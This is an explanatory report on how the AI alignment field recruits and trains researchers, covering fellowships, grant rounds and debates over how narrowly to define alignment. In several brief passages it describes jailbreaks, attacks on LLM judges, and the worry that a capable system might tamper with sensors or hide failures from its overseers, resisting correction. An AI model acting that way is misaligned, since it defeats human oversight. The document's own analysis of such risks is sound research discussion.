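In the early 1990s neuroscience had many experimenters and few theorists. Charles Stevens, a professor at the Salk Institute, proposed turning people trained in physics, mathematics, engineering or computer science into theoretical neuroscientists by placing them in experimental laboratories. According to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*, the Sloan Foundation gave five centres $7 million over three years to do this in 1994 and renewed the grants in 1997. The Swartz Foundation became a co-sponsor in 2000, according to its *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology*. It later added centres at six more institutions. Most of the money paid for postdocs from the physical sciences.

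These postdocs brought their own funding, which mattered because a laboratory head who pays a postdoc from her main research grant needs results quickly, and a physicist who knows no biology cannot produce them. Ann Kennedy, now a neuroscientist at Scripps Research, told The Transmitter that her fellowship let her supervisor take a chance on her without risking his own money. The fellows had time to learn how experiments work, and they met the fellows and faculty of the other centres every year.

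The programme supported more than 100 postdocs over three decades before the Swartz Foundation, short of money, decided to end it. Paul Miller, who directs the centre at Brandeis University, remembers only a handful of places doing computational neuroscience when the programme began. He thinks every major research university now probably has a professor with those skills. Cheaper computers and better recording methods probably account for some of that growth. The best record of who stayed is a partial one, *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis*. It lists former trainees with faculty or research posts, such as Albert Compte, who leads a theoretical neurobiology group in Barcelona, but it doesn't show what share of all trainees remained in neuroscience.

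The Burroughs Wellcome Fund (BWF), an American medical charity, helps people slightly later in their careers. Since 1999 its Career Awards at the Scientific Interface have supported researchers who move into biology from the physical, mathematical and computational sciences and engineering. Each award provides $560,000 over five years, covering the end of a postdoc and the first three years in a faculty job (Conn and Laney, 2025, *Science Philanthropy Stories*). *BWF Announces 2023 Career Awards at the Scientific Interface Recipients* gives an earlier figure of $500,000. The fund made ten awards in 2025, committing $5.6 million.

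An award like this should make an unusual candidate easier to hire, because she arrives with several years of research money. It also supports her through the years when a targeted grant would normally run out and she would drift back to her old subject. Conn and Laney credit the awards with helping people move into biology, but they give no figures for how many stayed. Both schemes look well designed, but the evidence that they worked is mostly participants' testimony.

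### Alignment's fellowships

Alignment's best-known training programmes are much shorter. MATS lasts 12 weeks. Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program work for four months on questions that the company's own researchers propose. PIBBSS, whose initials stand for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruits from other sciences for about three months at a time. (The organisation behind it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.)

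| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | PIBBSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni or fellows | 446 before the 2026 programmes | More than 200 since early 2025 | More than 73 since 2022 |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month | $3,850 a week | $3,000 to $4,000 a month |
| Computing budget | Up to $16,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | No figure given |
| Reported outcome | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety | Over 65% published work from the fellowship, and over 35% joined Anthropic | Posts in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research |

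An Anthropic fellow's stipend and computing budget come to about $125,000 over four months, excluding the mentor's time. A MATS fellow on a technical project who used the whole computing budget would cost about $60,000, well above Kidd's $40,800, and MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three grants worth $1,686,290 from Open Philanthropy in 2025, but not the number of fellows they covered.

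All three accept people from outside machine learning. Anthropic requires neither a doctorate nor published papers, and has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. MATS Research, the non-profit behind MATS, welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. But its selection method for summer 2026 put them at a disadvantage. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, and MATS scored applicants for experimental projects with this formula:

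score = 0.50 × *r* × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

Here *R* is research skill, *T* is technical skill and *S* is soft skills such as communication. The multiplier *r* is 1 for experience directly relevant to the project, 0.85 for experience from an adjacent area and 0.60 for experience from a distant one. If two applicants each get 80 out of 100 for *R*, *T* and *S*, the one with directly relevant experience scores 80 overall and the one from a distant field scores 64. Machine-learning engineering also made up half of the technical mark. About 600 people got through this stage, and a physicist had to be considerably better than her rivals to be one of them. This scoring may be sensible for a 12-week project, but it favours people who have already started to move into the field.

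PIBBSS looks for people who score low on this formula. In one cohort of 20, PIBBSS counted about four fellows from physics and complex systems, about four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and others from fields such as philosophy. Most have a doctorate or are working on one, so they are beginners in alignment but not in research. In its 2024 retrospective, PIBBSS describes Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research and found that certain features inside language models tend to occur together, contrary to a common assumption. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how models learn and may go on to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Six of the eight mentors who gave ratings scored the results at least 7 out of 10. These cases are encouraging, but PIBBSS chose which ones to describe, and it admits that fellows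 needed more support after the programme ended.

### Whether the fellowships add researchers

A high share of alumni in the field does not prove that a fellowship brought them there. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including these three. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, estimates that funders have spent at least $70 million on such training.

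MATS reports more than most programmes. In an earlier survey, 78% of the alumni who replied said that their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. But only 46% of alumni replied, and "possibly" can mean a very small chance. Thomas-Walters considers the most important finding to be that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered alignment without the programme.

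The cost of adding a researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. At $40,800 each, 100 fellows cost $4.08 million. If 80 of them end up working on AI safety, that is $51,000 for each one. But if 60 of those 80 would have done so without the programme, it has added only 20 people, at $204,000 each. The number added is smaller still if some of those 20 took jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have filled.

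Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows just above the cutoff with applicants just below it. Programmes already have the scores, and a search of public profiles could show who was working on AI safety 18 months later. The method should suit fellowships, because selectors are poor at ranking closely matched candidates. In one set of ratings covering 60 junior researchers, the two who eventually did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

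A single programme is probably too small for this. Suppose 80% of 30 fellows just above the cutoff enter the field, compared with 65% of 30 applicants just below it. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves such a gap, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 30 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. A gap of 15 points could therefore easily be luck. With ten programmes of this size the standard error falls to under 4 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

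In a reply to the audit, Kidd argued that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner, not to find people who would never have entered. That is a reasonable aim if dangerous AI systems may be only a few years away. In the earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Kidd also pointed to new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says it would not exist without MATS. One such organisation may matter more than many ordinary placements, and a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would probably miss it.

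### Hiring specialists directly

An employer that needs a particular skill can also hire someone who has it. A complexity theorist on a salary can pay her rent before referees in the new field know of her, and her employer pays for the time she spends learning. But employers in alignment seem reluctant to take this risk. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who mostly wanted people who could work with little supervision from the first day. They trusted a recommendation from an alignment researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications, and one complained that professors call all their students brilliant.

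An outsider with an excellent record may therefore know nobody whose recommendation would help her. A fellowship gives her a few months with a mentor who can vouch for her, which may be as valuable as the training. Of the 123 alumni who replied when MATS asked in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

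The largest companies hire differently for the job of building safety methods into their products. These engineers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, the work takes years of software experience and nobody can study it outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. Fellowships and university courses are unlikely to supply such people.

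### Companies and universities

More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, so its programme works partly as a long job interview. The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes the varied paths taken by alumni of another programme. Some had started or returned to doctorates at Oxford and Imperial College, one had co-founded a safety company, and another was a postdoc who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in his spare time. Three said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful.

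Universities find it hard to compete for these people. PrincInt advertised postdoctoral posts in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, an Anthropic fellow in Canada receives 4,300 Canadian dollars a week. Over a full year that would be about 224,000, roughly two and a half to three times the postdoc's salary. The fellow needs no doctorate and also gets a computing budget of US$15,000 a month, which over a year would exceed that salary.

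Much of this advantage comes from money. Anthropic's fellows mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, so a university group given the same budget could run many of the same experiments. The company also influences what its fellows study, because they choose from projects that its researchers propose. A university student has a better chance of working on a question that no company finds useful, if a professor there can supervise the work.

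In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern deep learning, publicly invited some of the senior people in AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams do not slow a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company must reach very powerful AI before a less responsible rival does, but accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that companies have far more information and resources.

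Some had already left, including Joe Benton (2026), who explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* in September that he was joining METR because competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Bengio also needs staff for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to try to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he wrote that it lacked time and people.

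If many experienced researchers took his advice, independent organisations would gain people who can lead projects, whom METR has struggled to find at any salary. The companies would lose some of the people best placed to make their most powerful models safer, work that outsiders could not easily do. Universities might gain little, since Benton was not moving to one and Bengio was not asking researchers to join one.

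### Who would supervise the beginners

Critics of the beginners-first view reply that beginners need someone to teach them. The managers in the MATS Research interviews said they had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money for more. Several managers also thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close guidance.

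Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as the 2025 count found working full-time in the whole field. MATS has about 100 mentors for every 120 fellows. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows would need about 830 mentors even if each mentor took part twice a year. Other programmes may assign more fellows to each mentor, and some mentors work in the field only part-time, but alignment cannot expand its training much further without more people qualified to provide it.

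Neuroscience lacked theorists but had experienced biologists, so Stevens could place his physicists in their laboratories. Alignment, by contrast, is short of experienced people, and many of those it has work for companies. A professor who moves into the field can supervise several doctoral students at once for years, and can help appoint other alignment researchers in her department. Even if she costs as much as 24 fellows, she may be the better use of the money if she goes on to train as many people thoroughly. Kidd seems to recognise the shortage, since MATS has been raising money for a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers.

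AI tools may make experience even scarcer. The managers expected AI agents to take over routine technical work within two to five years, so that they would need fewer juniors for it. They also found that experienced engineers got much more out of these agents, since juniors often accepted bad code that later had to be rewritten. A student who starts a doctorate now will finish around the end of that period, and will then need to choose worthwhile problems and recognise poor answers. Students mostly learn to do this by working for years with someone who already can.

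## The case for keeping alignment narrowly defined

Grants, open problems, benchmarks and fellowships could all draw more researchers into alignment. Some researchers already in the field doubt that this would produce more work on its founding problem, how to align systems more capable than their overseers. They expect most newcomers to choose easier problems, until "alignment" comes to mean those problems instead.

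### Searching under the streetlight

Alignment theorist John Wentworth set out this worry in a widely discussed essay, *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024). He compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a shared approach and then progress much faster. He now thinks most of its members choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them might decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, refers doubters to earlier posts, and tries to explain how it happened.

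His main explanation is a selection process. Two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field through MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the guarded diamond. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results. Funders can easily see that he has results, though it is very hard to measure whether they make anyone safer, so they keep paying him and he carries on. After many repetitions, most of the people left in the field are like Bob.

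An example with invented numbers shows when this process would make growth harmful. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive, and half choose the central problem and half choose easier ones. At each of two funding decisions, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough results to continue. That leaves 50 × 0.2² = 2 people on the central problem and 50 × 0.8² = 32 on easier ones. If 1,000 people arrive instead, 20 remain on the central problem and 320 on easier ones, so the share is the same but ten times as many people work on the central problem. Growth does harm only if it also lowers the odds of continuing to work on that problem. Suppose funders get used to productive applicants and become stricter, so that only 5% of those on the central problem pass each decision. Then 500 × 0.05² ≈ 1 person remains on it, compared with 2 when only 100 people arrived.

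Wentworth's worry is closer to this last case. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he accepted that most work in any field is poor, but said the problem in alignment was that the poor work had become the most popular. AI companies may add to this problem. If two respected safety researchers disagree about the danger, a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly has a reason to adopt the view that lets the company continue.

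Wentworth also thinks people avoid the hard part before any funder is involved. His example is Carol, who notices that if someone tampers with the sensors in the diamond problem, nobody may be able to detect the failure, so the usual method of finding a fault, fixing it and trying again would stop working. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier version. She can always justify this, for instance by saying the easier version will help with near-term systems. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts and that they will find it unfair.

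Wentworth blames the field's dependence on university effective altruism clubs, part of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because they mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a physics postdoc, who know enough applied mathematics to see that a tool from elsewhere might work on the hard part, and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field. Like Irving, he wants people who already have advanced technical training, though he does not insist on a doctorate and does not have one himself.

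### What his critics answered

Several replies questioned his examples. One commenter called his verdict on debate massively overconfident, arguing that nobody has proved that the theoretical objections to debate, or to existing approaches to the diamond problem, rule out an imperfect solution that works in practice. If so, Alice may have given up too early and Bob may be doing useful work.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, agreed that much everyday alignment work avoids the hard problem, but cautioned that many older researchers on language and vision had insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and missed the true nature of language. The networks went on to outperform their methods. Gao added that some of the most important papers on larger models got little attention when they came out. This history partly supports Wentworth's view, since it shows that popular work can be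 the wrong work, but also that experienced people can be wrong about what the real problem is. Wentworth replied that he thought better of interpretability than of most alignment research. He said it might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

Others thought the theoretical work he prefers also has a weakness, because it gives researchers few signs of whether they are on the right track. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier forum post, points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects the same of alignment. If good theoretical work shows no results for years, funders also cannot easily tell it from bad work, and Alice's successor will lose her grant even if she is right.

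The evidence that physicists would do better comes mostly from Wentworth's own experience, including meeting people at a theory conference called ILIAD who seemed to see ways to approach the hard problems. One physics doctoral student replied that they would like to help but knew of no way into the field except MATS, which they feared would lead to the research Wentworth criticises. Some of the people he wants may therefore be willing to work on alignment but lack a suitable way to start.

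About a year later, LessWrong users reviewed the forum's 2024 posts and were still divided over his. One reviewer thought that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another found his account of recruitment and avoidance insightful, but objected to treating alignment as a field with one given problem to solve. This reviewer thought a researcher could do great work by following her curiosity towards a deeper scientific understanding of AI.

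### Adversarial examples

Other fields offer a better test of the selection argument than invented researchers do. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to a photograph, often invisible to a person, could make a neural network misidentify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The standard version of the problem is a game in which the attacker receives a random image *x* with correct label *y* and looks for the change *δ* that does the most damage:

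maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *L* measures how wrong the classifier is and *ε* limits the size of the change. A common limit lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers then score a defence by how many altered images the classifier still gets right. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce this measure, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

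The topic grew rapidly. Carlini (2018), a reading list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, linked to a longer list of more than 1,000 papers when he last updated the reading list in November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the longer list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. A group at the university has continued it with a program that recognises similar papers, and found another 2,806 in the following year.

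Early in this boom, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what the work had to do with security, its usual justification. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used essentially the same rules, but could not find one real system whose attackers would need to make an invisible change. The usual example was a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Email spammers, who actually attack classifiers, write whatever gets their advertisement through rather than starting from a random message. Security researchers had studied spam and malicious software for years, but most of the newer papers had little connection with that work.

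Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence could score well under the standard rules and still be easy to fool. The best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within those rules. When the researchers changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, they fooled the classifier every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, usually within about six tries. Many defences also made classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, so an attacker who submitted ordinary photographs and waited for a mistake would have succeeded more often than against an undefended classifier.

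The scores were often wrong. Finding the single most damaging change is usually too hard, so researchers test a defence with the best attack they can devise, and a weak attack makes the defence look strong. By 2019, Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that progress was slow and that other researchers quickly found faults in the evaluation of most new defences.

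This looks very much like the selection process Wentworth describes. A clear score let thousands of people produce papers, although the score was only weakly connected to security. But Goodfellow partly disagreed with his own co-authors. He thought research on small changes could be valuable as basic science, and that the right trade-off between ordinary accuracy and defence depends on how often attackers are present. One defence that lowered ordinary accuracy was worthwhile only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

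Researchers in the field also learned from its failures. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others developed guidelines for attacking a defence before publishing it, and far fewer weak defences now attract attention. Training a classifier on adversarial examples still gives some advantage under these stricter tests.

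Many of these researchers have since turned to language models, where the danger is more realistic but progress is no easier. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade and that the new problems are worse defined. A jailbreak, for instance, is text that gets a model to produce something harmful despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and an attacker can fool that model too. People still find better attacks than automated methods do. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat the experiments.

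Unlearning is an example of a problem that lost its clear definition. It originally meant removing one item from a model's training, so that the result was indistinguishable from a model that had never seen the item. Researchers found exact solutions to this. Now they want a model to forget everything about biological weapons but remain good at biology, and nobody can say precisely what would count as success.

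Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that showing a real danger can be valuable even when the problem is vague. But for scientific understanding they recommend returning to small, formal problems, because a field that cannot solve those is unlikely to solve larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for more realistic rules seven years before Rando and colleagues asked for more precise ones. So a researcher who leaves an easy problem for a more realistic one also needs some way of knowing whether she has found anything. The research on easier problems still had some value. Carlini and Javier Rando now work at Anthropic, and their experience of breaking image classifiers is useful for testing language models.

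### How "alignment" came to mean training chatbots

Transformer reports that modern alignment research grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Yudkowsky worried about threats to human survival, such as an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. Many machine-learning researchers now use "alignment" for the more ordinary task of training a chatbot to give the answers people prefer.

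The change began with alignment researchers themselves. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on human comparisons when nobody could write down exactly what they wanted. People see two pieces of behaviour and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each a score *r* that predicts these choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

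If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main system to get high scores. In 2022 OpenAI applied this to language models and described the result as aligning them with their users' intentions. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

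The technique was very successful in practice and helped make chatbots usable by the public. It also gave academics alignment research they could do, especially after a Stanford group found a simpler method in 2023 that needed no separate reward model. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of safety research, treats the 2022 paper as a representative and influential contribution to controlling AI systems. The review also notes that earlier work on training agents mostly addressed technical difficulties, while more recent studies explicitly mention human goals.

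But the founding problem of alignment arises when raters can no longer judge the answers, so better preference training may make products much more pleasant without bringing that problem closer to a solution. This is hard for outsiders to see because both kinds of work are called alignment. A company can report progress on alignment when it has only made its chatbot more polite, a form of the safetywashing that Ren and colleagues described. A funder who supports anything called alignment may also pay for ordinary product development.

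Preference training can still help with the original problem, since debate also trains systems on human judgement. Both meanings of "alignment" are now in use, and some researchers add an adjective to separate them. Wentworth calls work on systems built with current methods "prosaic alignment" and thinks it makes no progress on the hard problems. A narrow definition would not have prevented this change in meaning, because preference training came from inside the field and spread when companies found it useful.

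### The four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability"

Interpretability has a similar history, except that this time alignment researchers were the newcomers. In *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output |
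| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, which has close ties to alignment |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

An example of the narrow technical meaning is explaining how a language model continues the sequence ABABA. Some components find an earlier A and others attend to whatever came after it, so the model predicts B. Researchers call these components induction heads.

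Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, when he worked on image recognition at OpenAI. The dominant method in that field highlighted the pixels that most affected a network's answer, and many people had begun to doubt it. Olah wanted a name for a different approach, which was to work out what the parts of a network compute. The approach was new in image recognition, but when his group turned to language models in 2021, others had been doing similar work there since about 2016. That older community had had its own workshop since 2018 and a track at a major language conference since 2020.

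The two groups hardly knew each other. Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning, often because they believed that advanced AI threatened human survival, and they shared results on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing because it might help others build more powerful AI. When they began to publish at conferences, members of the older community complained that they were reinventing known methods and ignoring years of relevant papers. By then even specialists found it hard to say what made research mechanistic. One popular guide counted a technique for altering a model's internal activity as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited for that technique.

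Researchers in the older community, who had complained, then began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability, because students wanted supervisors in the field and funders wanted to support it. This was close to relabelling, but the newcomers had also contributed research. They explained how components work together, where earlier studies had mostly described them one at a time, and they popularised a method for separating the many concepts that a single artificial neuron may respond to. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of the split, credit the newcomers with the field's new popularity and resources.

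The communities have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) presents a joint list of unsolved problems from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Apollo Research, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of how far it has spread.

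Not everyone in AI safety thinks the growth was good. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and some grant-makers. In late 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe had foreseen that alignment researchers might lose interest and take some of their funding with them, but expected others to continue because they want to understand the models they use. A field whose researchers have several motives can survive the loss of one, which is an argument for admitting people who don't share alignment's original concerns.

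### The argument for a broad definition

Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make a more general argument of this kind about AI safety, which they take to include much more than alignment. They object to defining AI safety by the risk of human extinction, for three reasons. That definition may exclude researchers who want safe systems but approach the subject differently. It may lead the public to think that AI safety is only about extreme scenarios. And people who find those scenarios implausible may resist sensible precautions.

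To find out what safety researchers actually study, they searched two large databases of publications up to November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. This gave 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. After removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, they had 383, about 14% of the total. They sorted these into eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least:

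| Risk | Example of what researchers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifying correctly when some of the data is mislabelled |
| Lack of monitoring | Explaining how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Choosing the wrong requirements or settings for a system |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that try dangerous actions while learning |
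| Adversarial attacks | Inputs altered to fool a classifier |
| Changing conditions | Systems that meet situations unlike their training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards |

Kasirzadeh summarises the results in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025). Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested a way to reduce some risk. She and Gyevnar see AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, which already has methods for aircraft, medicines and power stations.

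The search partly determined this result. Many papers in ordinary machine learning describe a method as robust, and a large part of alignment research appears only as preprints or forum posts, most of which the review left out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. A paper can also be useful against extinction without mentioning it, since a method for checking a stronger system's answers would help whatever its author feared. The review is good evidence that many people do peer-reviewed work they consider AI safety, but much weaker evidence of how people who call their field alignment spend their time.

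In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included more of those people by adding 1,397 papers from AI companies, safety organisations and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. In this larger set, the most common risk changed from noise and outliers to system misspecification, which includes faulty benchmarks. They compared these papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences and found shared problems, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, misuse and weak governance. Some topics were largely confined to one set, such as workplace management by algorithm in the ethics papers and self-improving systems in the safety papers.

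They also used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Over the years, safety papers had become more like the average ethics paper, but ethics papers had not moved towards safety in the same way. Supporters of a broad field could see this as cooperation, and Wentworth as dilution. Part of the shift may only be in writing style, because researchers increasingly use AI tools that make everyone's prose more alike.

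Kasirzadeh answers the objection that fixes for present systems will not work on superintelligent ones. She points out that aircraft safety developed over decades as engineers learned from failures, and says AI safety could develop in the same way. This depends on being able to see failures and survive them. Investigators can recover a crashed aeroplane and find the broken part, but Carol's problem was that a capable system might hide its failure from every sensor. If that can happen, gradual improvement may stop working when it matters most. If failures remain visible, as they mostly do today, gradual improvement is the better method. Much of the disagreement about how broad the field should be depends on whether failures will remain visible, which neither the history of aviation nor a count of papers can settle.

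A small group may also be wrong about which problem is central. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on AI systems that scheme against their users with ape-language studies from about 50 years ago, when committed researchers read too much into what their animals did. The paper takes scheming seriously, but raises the concern that the people who study it belong to a close community that already expects to find it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay, who had received support from MIRI, thought that MIRI had suffered from being an echo chamber and neglecting earlier research. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that its theoretical approach was hopeless. So a narrow field can also abandon the problem it was founded to solve if the few people working on it give up.

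### What share of the work, and of which problem

Wentworth and his critics disagree partly about facts and partly about definitions. People who define alignment differently could read the same papers and disagree about how many address the problem. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers that all claim to be about alignment, 10 are theory about systems more capable than people, 20 are experiments on debate or interpretability, 30 are about training chatbots on preferences, and 40 are about robustness to noise and attacks. A reader who accepts only the theory would count 10 papers. One who thinks the experiments are a step towards the same goal would count 30, and one who thinks the goal is reliable AI in general would count all 100.

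If Wentworth and his critics first agreed on a definition, the share of papers that meet it would become a factual question. Several people could classify the same papers independently, then report the share and how far they agreed. Neither Wentworth nor the critics who replied to him offer such a count. Some of their disagreement is also about the future. Wentworth and Gao have much the same problem in mind but differ over how much current research will help to solve it, and they can't settle that by classifying papers.

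Disagreement about the problem itself is wider outside the field. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most are not concerned about this threat. If alignment required its members to share that concern, it would turn away most of the people it could recruit.

But a field can define its problem narrowly without requiring researchers to have particular motives. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mainly object to testing researchers' beliefs, and Wentworth mainly objects to the choice of topics. A funder could meet much of both objections by paying only for work on overseeing systems that people cannot check, and not asking applicants for their views on extinction. The complexity theorist who studies debate because she likes the mathematics would qualify. A specialist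 in noisy data would qualify only if she could explain how her method helps when nobody knows the right answer.

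## How academics have responded to alignment so far

For more than ten years, funders have invited academics to work on AI safety, and many have applied. In the two large funding rounds for which both application and award numbers are public, there were at least eight applications for every award. It is harder to tell how many applicants were new to the subject, or how many other academics considered working on it but decided not to.

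### Grant rounds since 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran the first peer-reviewed grants programme on AI safety in 2015. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, reported in *And the winners are…* (2015) that FLI had received almost 300 proposals from around the world and that reviewers had recommended 37, or about 12%. The subjects included law and economics as well as computer science. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Tegmark expected to spend about $7 million, but the total in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* is $6.5 million, an average of about $176,000 per team.

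By FLI's count, the grants led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees organised or took part in 87 workshops. That is little more than one paper per team, though more may have appeared after the count. Coefficient Giving later thought the round had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do on safety, and had made the subject more respectable. But it was uncertain how large these benefits were and how much of them to credit to its own grant. FLI had planned to spend another $4 million on the areas that proved most promising, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its next round, in 2018, gave about $2 million to ten researchers, so most of the 37 teams would have needed another funder to continue.

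Open Philanthropy later funded academics itself. After a call for proposals in 2021, it recommended $15,700,072 for deep learning projects that might help with alignment. The recipients included David Bau at Northeastern University and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for interpretability, Michael Wellman at Michigan for measuring risks, and Samuel Bowman at New York University for better ways of using human feedback. Most already had careers in machine learning or a neighbouring subject, so the call reached the kind of people that advocates of recruitment want to attract. Bowman and another recipient, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, have since taken alignment roles at the AI company Anthropic.

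The US National Science Foundation, the main government funder of American computer science, started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. The first awards came to $10.9 million. The programme supported research on machine-learning systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe, including systems that control physical machines, so only some of it was alignment. But the grants came from a body that every American university respects, which helps with tenure in a way that private money may not.

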